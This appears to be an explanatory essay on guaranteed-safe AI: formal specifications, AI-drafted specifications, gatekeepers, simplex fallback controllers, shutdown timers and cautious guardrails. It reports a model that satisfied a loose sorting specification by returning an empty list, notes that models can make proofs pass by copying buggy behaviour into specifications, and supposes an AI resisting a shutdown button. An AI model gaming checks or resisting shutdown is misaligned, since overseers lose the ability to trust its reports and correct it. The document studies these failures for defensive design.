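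Ammann lists *reach-avoid supermartingales* among the certificates that ARIA's programme wants to support. Such a certificate is a function V that gives every state of the tank a non-negative number. V is at most 1 at the start and at least 1,000 wherever the liquid is too hot. At every step before the tank reaches either the goal or the danger, the expected value of V must fall by at least some fixed amount. Because V falls on average and is never negative, it has at most a one in a thousand chance of climbing from 1 to 1,000, and it can't keep falling forever. The liquid therefore reaches the goal without overheating on the way with probability at least 99.9%, although this version sets no deadline. An AI can train a neural network to find V, and the verifier then has to check only a single step from each state, rather than every possible sequence of steps.

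Proponents also describe an arrangement that needs less from the specification. The plant keeps a *fallback controller*, a simpler, trusted system that can take over from the AI, such as a thermostat that cuts the heater and runs cold water round the tank. The verifier checks only that, for the next step or two, the fallback controller could still bring the tank back to safety, which makes the proof much shorter. Somebody must still define which states are safe, and an omission from that definition does as much damage as before.

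### How much a specification takes in

Dalrymple and colleagues use an eight-level scale that ranks ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would give if it worked. The tank's specification is at level 3, like most that engineers write today. The table shows how all eight levels apply to the tank.

| Level | How people specify safety | What this could mean at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They write no specification | The AI sets the heater unchecked |
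| 1 | Human judges assess the system | Engineers look over the schedules |
| 2 | They use ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Don't let the tank become dangerous" |
| 3 | They write formal requirements by hand for limited properties | The liquid stays below 60 °C |
| 4 | They use formal logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some terms | No fumes while a person is nearby, where a network reads the camera images |
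| 5 | AI writes many small formal parts, and people audit all of them | Separate clauses on temperature, pressure, fumes and leaks |
| 6 | They write formal requirements by hand for comprehensive properties | Nobody at the plant comes to harm |
| 7 | They encode everything people might want, in every context | Every effect of the plant that anyone might care about |

Level 4 lets engineers use concepts that they cannot define by hand, but an AI searching for plans may find one that the network classifies incorrectly. If AI drafts the specification, as many researchers now hope, the result is at level 5, provided that people audit the parts. The ranking assumes that the method used at each level succeeds, so a correct level 3 specification protects the plant better than a level 5 specification whose auditors missed a mistake.

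The examples in the 2024 paper vary greatly in difficulty. In one, an AI translates a program from C to Rust, and the new program must behave the same as the old one and be free of certain kinds of security vulnerability. The old program supplies most of the specification, and the world model needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

A faithful translation of an old program reproduces its mistakes. Another example in the paper is rebuilding old software without its bugs, which requires a statement of what the software was meant to do. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI to infer this from the code. But where there is a bug, the code differs from what was intended, and the code alone may not show how.

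Their medical agent is far harder to specify. It must diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, relative to a model of the human body and its surroundings. It is unclear what formula would express "effective", since a treatment may lengthen a patient's life but make it miserable, and patients weigh length and quality of life differently. Some other medical tasks are about as easy to specify as the tank task. For example, a single inequality can state that a drug pump must never deliver more than a set dose per hour.

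### From what people want to a formula

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. Each reading can be stated formally, but proving that a program satisfies one doesn't help a user who meant the other. The main difficulty, according to Lahiri, is that only the user can say which specification is right.

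ARIA's programme funds tools for this work. Ammann says they should help people articulate requirements, draft them formally with AI, and audit and revise the drafts. At the plant, the engineers might first ask the operators what they know but have never written down, for example that the liquid gives off fumes above 50 °C. An AI would turn this into a clause and then look for schedules that satisfy the draft but seem wrong. It might find one that holds the tank at 49 °C all night with nobody on duty. The engineers would decide whether to allow this, and the AI would revise the draft.

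TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, applies a similar method to programming. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which output is right. Someone who wants the shared elements of two lists might see that a program returns [2, 2] for the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. By rejecting this output, they make clear that they want each element only once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

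The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the method is attractive because people can judge an example without reading a formula. Its weakness is that people get questions only about points on which the candidates differ. If every draft of the tank's specification omits fumes, TiCoder's users will not be asked about them.

Designers could instead infer a specification from records of people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many different goals usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data, and that this method typically produces a model nobody can interpret.

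### Experiments with AI-written specifications

Researchers have tested AI drafting of specifications mainly on short programs. A program's specification usually has a *precondition*, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which states what must be true of its output. The verifier will reject correct programs if the specification is too strict and accept wrong ones if it is too loose, which is the worse error for safety.

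The loosest postcondition is "true", which every program satisfies (*Spec-Harness*, 2026). In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show how far this can inflate a success rate. They reproduced an existing system in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On 164 simple problems with ten attempts each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The result shows that "verified" can mean almost nothing, but it is weak evidence of what models do when asked for a real specification, because the system's prompt gave the model an example without a postcondition.

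Their own system is stricter and rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could explain some of these failures. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and passed their tests, only 40.7% also passed a check of the specification itself. In many cases, the program was right but the specification fell short of what the problem required.

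Strictly empty requirements seem uncommon. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,716 attempts by five models to write specifications and proofs for 762 tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Of the 7,081 accepted attempts that could be assessed, about 1.5% had a provably trivial condition. But 23.6% gave the wrong verdict on at least one concrete example, and only 42.3% passed every check. Many of the other failures show only that Verus could not prove the AI's specification equivalent to a reference, so the true share of bad specifications is probably between about a quarter and somewhat more than half.

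One task in that study was to return a shortest list from a collection. The AI's specification required the right length but did not require that the list come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. The reference specifications had similar faults. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. AI can also catch omissions in the references. One reference, for finding the smallest number in an array, did not require the answer to be in the array, but all 11 accepted AI versions did.

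A loose specification is especially risky when an AI is looking for the easiest way to satisfy it. In one of Lahiri's examples, expert reviewers rated a specification for finding the common elements of two lists as "strong", but it only required every element of the result to be in both lists, so an empty result would satisfy it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a case in which a model exploited such a gap. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the original list and occurs once in the result. If the result is empty, both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number, so the requirement is met. The model returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it.

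Contest problems allow a fairer test of whether models can state what a problem asks. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to write specifications for 581 problems from the programming site Codeforces. The tests included "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right, and GPT-5.3-Codex got 57.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77% if the tests had checked only whether a specification accepts what it should, so many of its specifications failed only by accepting invalid inputs or wrong answers.

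A model may be able to solve a problem without being able to specify it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly and found that it could write a correct Python program for 153 of them. It was also unreliable at checking its own work, passing 49 of 191 faulty specifications.

The hardest case is code that may be wrong, which anyone rebuilding old software faces. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written problem and a C program for it, without saying whether the program was correct. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. For the 903 wrong programs, each model wrote a usable and faithful specification only about a quarter of the time. About 11% of the well-formed specifications let the faulty program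 pass. In 60% of those cases, the code had misled the model into describing what the program did instead of what the problem required.

Feedback from the verifier can make specifications less faithful. GPT-5.5 wrote its largest share of faithful specifications after one round of repair, and the share fell in later rounds. Among correct programs, proofs succeeded most often when the models saw only the code (22.7%, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the written problem). An AI can improve its chance of a successful proof by writing a specification that copies the program's behaviour, including any bugs. An automatic classifier labelled the specifications and agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

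A failed proof does not always mean a bad specification. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that AI-written preconditions and postconditions kept the intended behaviour in 92% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. When a proof fails despite a good specification, the gatekeeper blocks the program, which is safe but may keep a correct program from being used.

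Newer models have overtaken those in all these experiments, so the error rates have probably fallen. But in the experiment with faulty programs, GPT-5.5 wrote well-formed specifications for 81% of the programs, against 54% and 57% for the other two models, yet it was faithful only slightly more often than they were. The problems also made drafting easier than usual because they came with a full written statement and plenty of test cases. The engineers at the plant would have to produce both themselves.

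### Errors that remain, and what the general limits would catch

Even after drafting and revising the tank's specification with care, the engineers may have omitted a hazard, such as fumes. If the fumes could kill people, a general limit on added harm would block the schedule, provided the world model predicts both the fumes and their effects. If the fumes would only spoil a neighbour's crops, a limit meant for catastrophes would probably allow the schedule.

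The specification may also use a poor proxy. Suppose it limits the thermometer's reading instead of the liquid's temperature. When nobody stirs the tank, the liquid near the heater can boil while the thermometer stays cool. If one schedule in ten thousand has this fault, an operator choosing by habit would almost never encounter it, but an AI searching a million schedules for the cheapest would find about a hundred. If stirring costs money, these may well be among the cheapest. A general limit helps only if it applies to what happens in the liquid and does not rely on the same reading.

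A vacuous requirement is easier to detect. For example, the engineers might require the liquid to stay below 60 °C "whenever the heater is above 12", but the dial stops at 10, so every schedule satisfies this. The general limits would still block a schedule that threatened lives, but nothing would protect the pump, the product or the building from lesser damage. The engineers can ask the verifier to prove that every possible schedule satisfies the requirement, as Wang and colleagues did with programs in *VerusEval*. They can also submit a schedule they know is dangerous and see whether the gatekeeper stops it. These tests only help with mistakes, because a principal who left the requirement empty on purpose would not run them.

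Finally, a specification can become outdated. If the plant switches to a solvent that is dangerous at 50 °C, the old limit of 60 °C remains in the formula and the proofs still succeed. A *runtime monitor*, which compares observations with the world model's predictions during operation, may raise no alarm, because the new liquid can warm up just as the model predicts. The general limit handles this change better if someone has entered the new solvent's properties in the world model, because it refers to harm rather than a particular temperature. Requiring monthly verification would help only if the engineers reread the specification each time as well as rerunning the proof.

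Most mistakes in a task specification will cause too little harm to violate the general limits. A wrong diagnosis harms one patient, and a mistranslated payment program may pay the wrong supplier. The harm can still add up when many people use the same system. If a medical AI's specification omits a drug interaction that kills one patient in 100,000, each recommendation may satisfy a strict limit on added risk, but about 500 out of 50 million patients would die.

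## How general limits and task requirements are combined in one check

A gatekeeper that enforces both general safety limits and a task specification needs a rule for combining them. Designers can require every plan to satisfy both, or rank the requirements so that a general limit takes priority when it conflicts with the task. They can also keep a smaller set of requirements in reserve for conditions that the task specification does not cover. Engineers developed most of these methods for aircraft, robots and cars, and proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have borrowed them.

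### Requiring a plan to meet every requirement

The simplest rule is a *conjunction*, under which a plan passes only if it meets every requirement on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification could be a conjunction of inequalities, each of which bounds the probability of reaching certain states. If ψ_G scores a plan against the general limits and ψ_T scores it against the task specification, the gatekeeper might demand:

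ψ_G(π, m) ≥ 0.999999 and ψ_T(π, m) ≥ 0.95

The two thresholds have to stay separate. If designers averaged the scores instead, a plan that always did its job but had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe would score 0.98, the same as a plan that never caused a catastrophe but failed at its job 4% of the time.

Conjunction works well when different people write the layers, because an extra requirement can only reduce the number of plans that pass. A principal who writes a careless task specification therefore cannot loosen the general limits.

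If a general limit and a task requirement conflict, no plan can pass the combined check. Suppose a vent at the chemical plant is blocked, and any heating schedule that warms the solvent enough for the pump also releases enough fumes to break a general limit. The gatekeeper rejects every schedule, the heater stays off and the plant loses a day's production. This is acceptable because a cold tank is safe. Blocking every steering command would not make a car on a motorway safe, because the car would keep moving.

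### Ranking the rules

For its driving example, the 2024 paper uses a method from the self-driving car developer nuTonomy. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a *rulebook* as a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r assigns every possible trajectory x a number r(x) that measures how badly x breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed-limit rule, r(x) might be the number of seconds spent above 45 km/h. For a rule against hurting people, it might be the energy of the impact on their bodies.

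Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. When the rules are ranked in a single list, this means comparing the trajectories on the top rule and moving down the list only to break ties. A car that cannot stop in time for an obstacle will therefore cross a double white line to avoid it if "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line".

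The ranking can settle moral questions. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave a car's planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. At 9.5 metres per second, the car could not brake hard enough to avoid a crash. When the rules treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rules ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault above avoiding other collisions, the planner stayed in its lane and chose a faster crash with a vehicle driving on the wrong side. Censi and colleagues think national or global regulations should set such priorities after public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers alone.

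Rulebooks suit the layered arrangement in one respect. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a preference that the existing rules have settled. They suggest writing a base rulebook and adding local rules for each country. General limits could form such a base, with each principal's task requirements added below them.

However, a rulebook cannot serve as the safety check on its own, because it only ranks plans and cannot reject them all. Censi and colleagues designed it this way because a car must still choose the least terrible option when all its options are terrible. But if an AI proposes ten ways to run a factory and all of them are deadly, the check should reject all ten.

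Strict priority can also give tiny differences too much weight. If the top rule scores the probability of a catastrophe, a plan with a risk of one in a billion beats a plan with a risk of two in a billion, even if the safer plan fails to do the job at all. Designers can avoid this by scoring only the excess over a tolerated risk δ:

r(x) = max(0, risk of x − δ)

Every plan within the limit then scores zero on the top rule, so the choice between them depends on the task requirements. If all the rules have this form, the rulebook selects a plan that meets every requirement whenever one exists, as a conjunction would, and the two methods differ only when no such plan exists.

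### Keeping a smaller specification in reserve

A task specification depends on assumptions about its setting. The specification for a self-driving car may assume that the cameras can see the lane markings, which is false in heavy snow. In the 2024 paper's driving example, the car obeys its full rulebook in a stated range of scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them. A backup system maintains the core specification using a world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. In the snow, the core specification might require only that the car stop at the side of the road without hitting anyone.

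In practice, this core will probably consist of a few physical conditions that stand in for the general limits. The generic backstop is a natural candidate for the core because it is supposed to apply everywhere, but a limit on added harm needs a detailed world model that connects the AI's actions to people's health, while a backup system is useful because it can work with a crude one.

Safety engineers have an older reason for keeping the core small. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers separate the parts of a system that deal with hazards from those that do its ordinary work, so that as little as possible needs the highest level of assurance. They would guard AI components with simpler systems, and those with still simpler ones, until the last guard is conventional engineering that people fully understand. They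 also warn that protective equipment brings its own hazards. For instance, a fire suppression system can fail, so engineers have to analyse that failure too.

### How the fallback controller takes over

Engineers call this arrangement a *simplex architecture*. An *advanced controller*, in this case the AI, normally runs the system. A *decision module* monitors the system for danger and switches control to the fallback controller when necessary. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional design, in which engineers certify the decision module and the fallback controller beforehand, so the system stays under control even if the advanced controller has bugs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre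 in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

Certifying a fallback controller in advance is hard when the system is complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for it, and proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have taken up their version. At the chemical plant, it would repeat five steps every minute:

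1. The AI proposes one command, such as "heater at 8".
2. The fallback controller adds a way out, such as "then heater off and cold water on".
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against the world model. The tank must stay safe at every step, under every disturbance that the model allows, even if the last command continues forever.
4. If the sequence passes, the decision module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
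5. The plant carries out the first command in the stored sequence. The decision module then deletes that command, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the liquid is at 52 °C. If the heater runs at 8 for a minute and cold water follows, the model predicts a worst-case peak of 57 °C, so the sequence passes and the heater runs. A minute later the AI proposes "heater at 9". The worst case is now 61 °C, so the decision module rejects the proposal. The plant instead carries out the next command in the stored sequence, "heater off and cold water on". The AI regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes.

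Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that the model is accurate, the plant starts with a safe sequence, and the decision module replaces it only with other safe sequences. If a check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and uses the stored sequence.

The decision module checks the AI's commands only a step or two ahead, but the recovery that follows them must be safe indefinitely. For many systems, the recovery ends in a stop, such as a car parked at the roadside or a drone on the ground. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but they can fly in separate circles until people intervene.

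In the traditional design, engineers must prove in advance that the fallback controller keeps the system safe from every state in which it might take over. The black-box design requires no advance proof about the fallback controller, because the decision module checks each recovery while the system is running. Systems with no natural resting place are an exception. For these, Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending the recovery in a region where a simple controller keeps the system stable, and engineers must prove that this simple controller works.

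The method performed well when Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of more than two F-16 fighters. As the fallback, they used neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near-collision. When the decision module enforced a distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. That last margin of six inches is enough in a simulation that predicts the aircraft's motion exactly, but gusts of wind make real aircraft less predictable. The researchers allowed for disturbances in a separate test with seven robots, and the calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

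A decision module that rejects everything is also safe, so the design is useful only if the fallback controller usually finds a safe sequence of actions. If no such sequence exists at the start, the proof does not apply and the AI should not take charge. If the AI later proposes something irreversible, such as releasing a modified microbe into a river, recovery is impossible, so the decision module will always reject it. Designers who want the AI to take such actions must rely on the other layers. If the world model is wrong, the stored sequence may be unsafe, and a runtime monitor can at best detect this in time.

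### Time limits and shutdown timers

Designers who deploy an AI for a limited period and then verify it again have to choose how long that period is. A shorter period makes the proof easier, because the verifier has less of the future to cover, but it also leaves less time to prepare the next proof. If verification takes twenty minutes, a ten-minute plan will expire before the next one is verified. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, so a time limit also needs a fallback controller.

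Dalrymple prefers a shutdown timer to a shutdown button. An AI that wants to finish a task has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. With a timer, the AI knows when it will stop, and its score covers only the time before that. Slow schemes for gaining power become less attractive because they would not raise its score in time. People also get a regular opportunity to change the AI's instructions, provided that the AI has not killed them or impaired their judgment. This assumes that the AI cares only about its score for the period, which nobody can yet verify for a large neural network.

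Bloomfield and Rushby describe how operating experience can support each renewal. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failure. But if engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that it has no faults, they can expect roughly another 10n hours without failure. So 10,000 hours of testing could justify a first year in which all the copies together run for 100,000 hours, and that year's record would help justify the next. This method suits a fallback controller better than the AI, because the initial confidence has to come from understanding how the system works.

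As with the buried waste, a specification with a time limit guarantees nothing about what happens afterwards unless it also sets conditions for the end of the period. If an AI is scored only until midnight, leaving the tank at 59 °C and rising doesn't lower its score. The black-box design partly addresses this by requiring a recovery that stays safe forever, though only as judged by the designers' list of safe states.

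### An illustrative example: balancing an electricity grid

Ammann lists balancing an energy grid among the uses that ARIA hopes its programme will make possible, and describes systems in which engineers certify a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together. The following example and all its numbers are invented to show how the layers would work in such a system.

An AI runs the grid for a region of two million people. Every four hours it proposes a plan that sets the output of the power stations, charges or drains large batteries and, if necessary, disconnects some customers. Supply must match demand at all times. When it falls short, the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 hertz, and a large drop can black out the whole region.

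Two general limits apply. Compared with leaving the fallback controller in charge, a plan may add at most one in a million to the chance that ten or more people die within a week. The plan may also send commands only to equipment on an approved list. The grid company adds three task requirements:

- The frequency stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz, with probability at least 99.9%.
- No power line carries more than its rated load, with probability at least 99.9%.
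- The batteries are at least 30% full at the end, with probability at least 99%.

The fallback controller is a simple program that holds some gas-fired power stations in reserve. If supply still falls short, it disconnects districts in rotation for half an hour each but keeps the hospitals connected. It must satisfy only a core specification, which requires that the frequency stay above 49 hertz and the hospitals keep their power. The fallback controller's world model allows for any amount of wind, whereas the main world model assumes the wind will be within 15% of the forecast.

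The verifier obtains these bounds for four plans:

| Requirement | Plan A: store wind power for the evening | Plan B: disconnect one district all night | Plan C: sell the stored power | Plan D: open a dam fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of ten or more deaths | At most 1 in 50 million | **Up to 1 in 400** | At most 1 in 20 million | At most 1 in 30 million |
| Approved equipment only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
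| Frequency in range | At least 99.96% | At least 99.99% | At least 99.94% | At least 99.98% |
| Lines within rated load | At least 99.95% | At least 99.99% | At least 99.93% | At least 99.97% |
| Batteries at least 30% full | At least 99.8% | At least 99.9% | **At most 4%** | At least 99.9% |
| Verdict | Passes | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |

Plan A charges the batteries while the wind blows and uses them when people come home and cook. It meets every requirement, and the decision module confirms at each step that the fallback controller could still take over.

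Plan B helps the grid by disconnecting 40,000 homes through a freezing night, which leaves plenty of power for everyone else. The plan meets the task specification because the company forgot to include a requirement about who may lose power and for how long. Only the general limit on deaths blocks it, and only because the world model includes the effects of cold on elderly people.

Plan C sells the stored power to a neighbouring region at a high price and finishes with the batteries nearly empty. The general limits allow this because the gas-fired stations can cover the shortfall and nobody is in danger, but the company's battery requirement blocks it. Without that requirement, an AI scored on four hours of profit would have good reason to empty the batteries every time.

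Suppose two power stations break down at once. The best plan the AI can find keeps the frequency and the lines within their limits but leaves the batteries at 10%. Under a strict conjunction, the gatekeeper blocks the plan, and the fallback controller starts disconnecting districts. If the company had ranked its own requirements and put the batteries last, the gatekeeper could accept the plan and everyone would keep their power. Combining ranked company requirements with absolute general limits seems better than any of the methods alone, since it lets a plan compromise on the company's convenience without relaxing the limits that protect people's lives.

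If the wind then drops far below the forecast, the main world model no longer applies, and its proofs no longer guarantee anything. The fallback controller takes over and maintains the core specification, although many homes lose power for half an hour. Engineers have to judge separately whether this controller is safe enough. The general limit on deaths does not settle this, because it only limits how much risk a plan adds compared with the fallback controller, and by that measure the fallback controller itself always adds none.

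Plan D opens a hydroelectric dam fully for one evening. The water stirs up lead from an old mine and carries it to a reservoir downstream, where it settles. Over the next ten years, about thirty people die from drinking the water. The plan passes every check because the company has no requirement about the river and the general limit counts only deaths within a week. The fallback controller could take back the grid at any moment, but that would not remove the lead from the reservoir.

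The designers could extend the limit from a week to ten years. The verifier would then catch Plan D, if the world model traces the lead. But the verifier would also have to bound the effects of Plan A over ten years. So much could happen in that time that the bound might rise from one in 50 million to one in a thousand, and the gatekeeper would then block Plan A too.

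## How strict the general limits should be

Designers face the trade-off between catching Plan D and allowing Plan A whenever they make the general limits stricter. They can do this by lowering the threshold, which is the highest risk a plan may carry, or by loosening the world model to allow for more possibilities, which raises the verifier's bounds on risk. Either way, the gatekeeper blocks more harmful plans and more useful ones.

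### Counting both kinds of mistake

In this invented example, an AI proposes 100 plans for a town's water supply. Ninety are harmless and ten would cause a disease outbreak, but nobody knows which are which. The verifier can only give an upper bound on each plan's risk of causing an outbreak, and the gatekeeper passes every plan whose bound is at or below the threshold. In each row, the last two columns count the mistakes if the gatekeeper passes the plans in that row and all the rows above it.

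| Verifier's bound on the risk | Harmless plans in this row | Harmful plans in this row | Harmless plans wrongly blocked | Harmful plans wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Up to 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Up to 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Up to 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

A plan that would cause an outbreak gets a low bound mainly when the world model omits something, such as a cracked pipe.

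As the threshold falls, more harmless plans are blocked for each additional harmful plan stopped. Lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 stops three more harmful plans and blocks ten more harmless ones, or about three for each. The next step, to 1 in 100,000, blocks 12.5 harmless plans for each harmful one, and the step after that blocks 30. If an outbreak is as bad as losing 20 useful plans, the town should stop at 1 in 100,000. If the harm were human extinction, losing almost any number of useful plans would be justified. Since the designers cannot see which plans are harmful, they would have no obvious reason to stop lowering the threshold before the gatekeeper blocked everything.

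Allowing for more uncertainty in the world model has a similar effect to lowering the threshold. If this made every bound ten times higher, the result would be the same as with a threshold ten times lower. In practice the bounds would rise unevenly. Extra uncertainty about rainfall, for example, would affect only the plans that depend on rain. Better information about the pipes could reduce both kinds of mistake, by lowering the bounds of harmless plans and raising those of harmful ones.

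*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm that has to judge arbitrary programs can block every one with a given dangerous behaviour and allow all the others. A gatekeeper can still stop all the dangerous programs by rejecting whatever it cannot prove safe, but then it will also reject some harmless ones.

### The paralysis objection

After Dalrymple and colleagues published their framework, Joe Collman argued in an online discussion that requiring an AI to be safe under a whole range of possible specifications would probably lead to paralysis. The AI might do nothing, or it might lock the world into whichever path those specifications rate as least harmful. That path need not be good, because the specifications describe safety and leave out most of what people want. An AI that ran the town's water this way might prevent anyone from building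 a new house, since every new connection slightly raises the risk of contamination.

In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, conceded that the most likely failure is an AI that does nothing. But some ambitious tasks can probably be specified without causing this paralysis. For example, Dalrymple's solar-panel robots could be required not to damage animals or irreversibly affect existing structures. Dalrymple added that such tasks may not be enough to end the "acute risk period", the time during which somebody else could build a catastrophic AI.

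Dalrymple thought lock-in would occur only if the specification handled causes or decisions differently from how he hoped. A reasonable threshold, such as one catastrophe per millennium, leaves many futures open. A plan that forced the world onto a single path would rule out far more than the threshold requires, and the proposed penalty on divergence would count against it.

Collman was not persuaded that the threshold helps, because most of the ways to avoid what a specification defines as a catastrophe might still be very undesirable. Collman also doubted that reducing any one simple quantity would always make the world safer. Reducing one to an extreme might work, but then the AI would do nothing useful. And an AI that can help in ways nobody had considered can probably also do unforeseen harm.

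The solar panel example is a good answer to the claim that a verified AI could do nothing at all, but it does not show that a general limit can be both strict and useful. A literal ban on damaging animals or altering buildings would stop the robots, because digging foundations kills worms and bolting a panel to a roof leaves holes. Someone has to decide which animals count and how much damage is acceptable. This is manageable for solar panels because installers and planning authorities already make such decisions, but there is no comparable practice for a limit that covers every possible task.

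The threshold answers Collman's original worry about lock-in. An AI with a fixed risk allowance gains nothing by using only half of it, so it has no reason to seek the least harmful path. Collman later points out, correctly, that plans that pass may still be bad. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the problem is what the specification omits. The task specification has to distinguish good plans from bad ones.

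A limit of one catastrophe per millennium is also less strict than it sounds, because it allows a risk of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. That may be tolerable for a burst dam but is far too high for extinction. An AI that submits a new plan every four hours makes about 2.2 million plans in a thousand years. If no other system needed a share of the allowed risk, each plan could carry a risk of up to about 1 in 2.2 million. The limit in the electricity example, one in a million per plan, would allow about two accidents per millennium that each kill ten or more people.

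### A guardrail that learns which theories to fear

Designers who use Knightian uncertainty still have to choose the set of possible distributions. If the set is too large, the AI cannot act. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the data to choose the set.

They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one of them is true. If the committee averages its members' estimates of a risk, the majority can pull the average away from the correct estimate. If it adopts the highest estimate, the true risk cannot exceed that estimate. Real theories are not equally plausible, so a guardrail should give less weight to far-fetched ones.

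Let D be the data so far and τ a theory. Its plausibility P(τ | D) is proportional to its plausibility before the data, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. Let h(τ) be the probability of harm that it predicts for a proposed action. The cautious theory τ̃ is the one with the largest product P(τ | D) × h(τ). If the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the true theory τ* eventually becomes the most plausible. From then on:

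P(τ* | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) h(τ*)

The first step holds because τ* is the most plausible theory, and the second holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the cautious theory does not underestimate the risk. The proof does not show how much data this takes.

An AI that acts on the world changes what it observes next, so its data are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least plausible and keep each theory whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any of these theories predicts. If the true theory had plausibility p before any data arrived, and α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk. This is because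 misleading data can make the true theory look implausible for a while, but the chance that its plausibility ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

Suppose the chemical plant is considering a new additive, and there are four theories about it:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted risk of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60% | 0.1% |
| Mildly reactive | 30% | 0.2% |
| Reactive when warm | 8% | 30% |
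| Explosive | 2% | 90% |

With α at 0.1, the guardrail keeps only the first two theories and reports a risk of 0.2%. At 0.05 it also keeps the third and reports 30%, and at 0.01 it keeps all four and reports 90%. The weighted average is 4.3%. So the designers have to choose both the threshold and α, and a poor choice of either can make the guardrail useless.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The list of theories must include the true one, and α depends on p, which nobody knows. The guardrail must calculate plausibilities correctly, which is usually intractable, and somebody must supply information about what counts as harm. When the true theory is missing, more data may not help. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories available are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses accumulate, first one theory and then the other will look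 almost certain, and this switching will continue forever.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high, so the AI's reward conflicts with its safety. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines how much each lever pays on average. This gives 1,024 possible theories of what the list is, all equally plausible at the start. The researchers ran 10,000 games of at most 25 pulls each.

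When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories, and sometimes did worse on both reward and explosions. With 1,024 equally plausible theories, a guarantee that holds with 95% probability requires α below about 0.00005, which is near the setting at which the AI does almost nothing.

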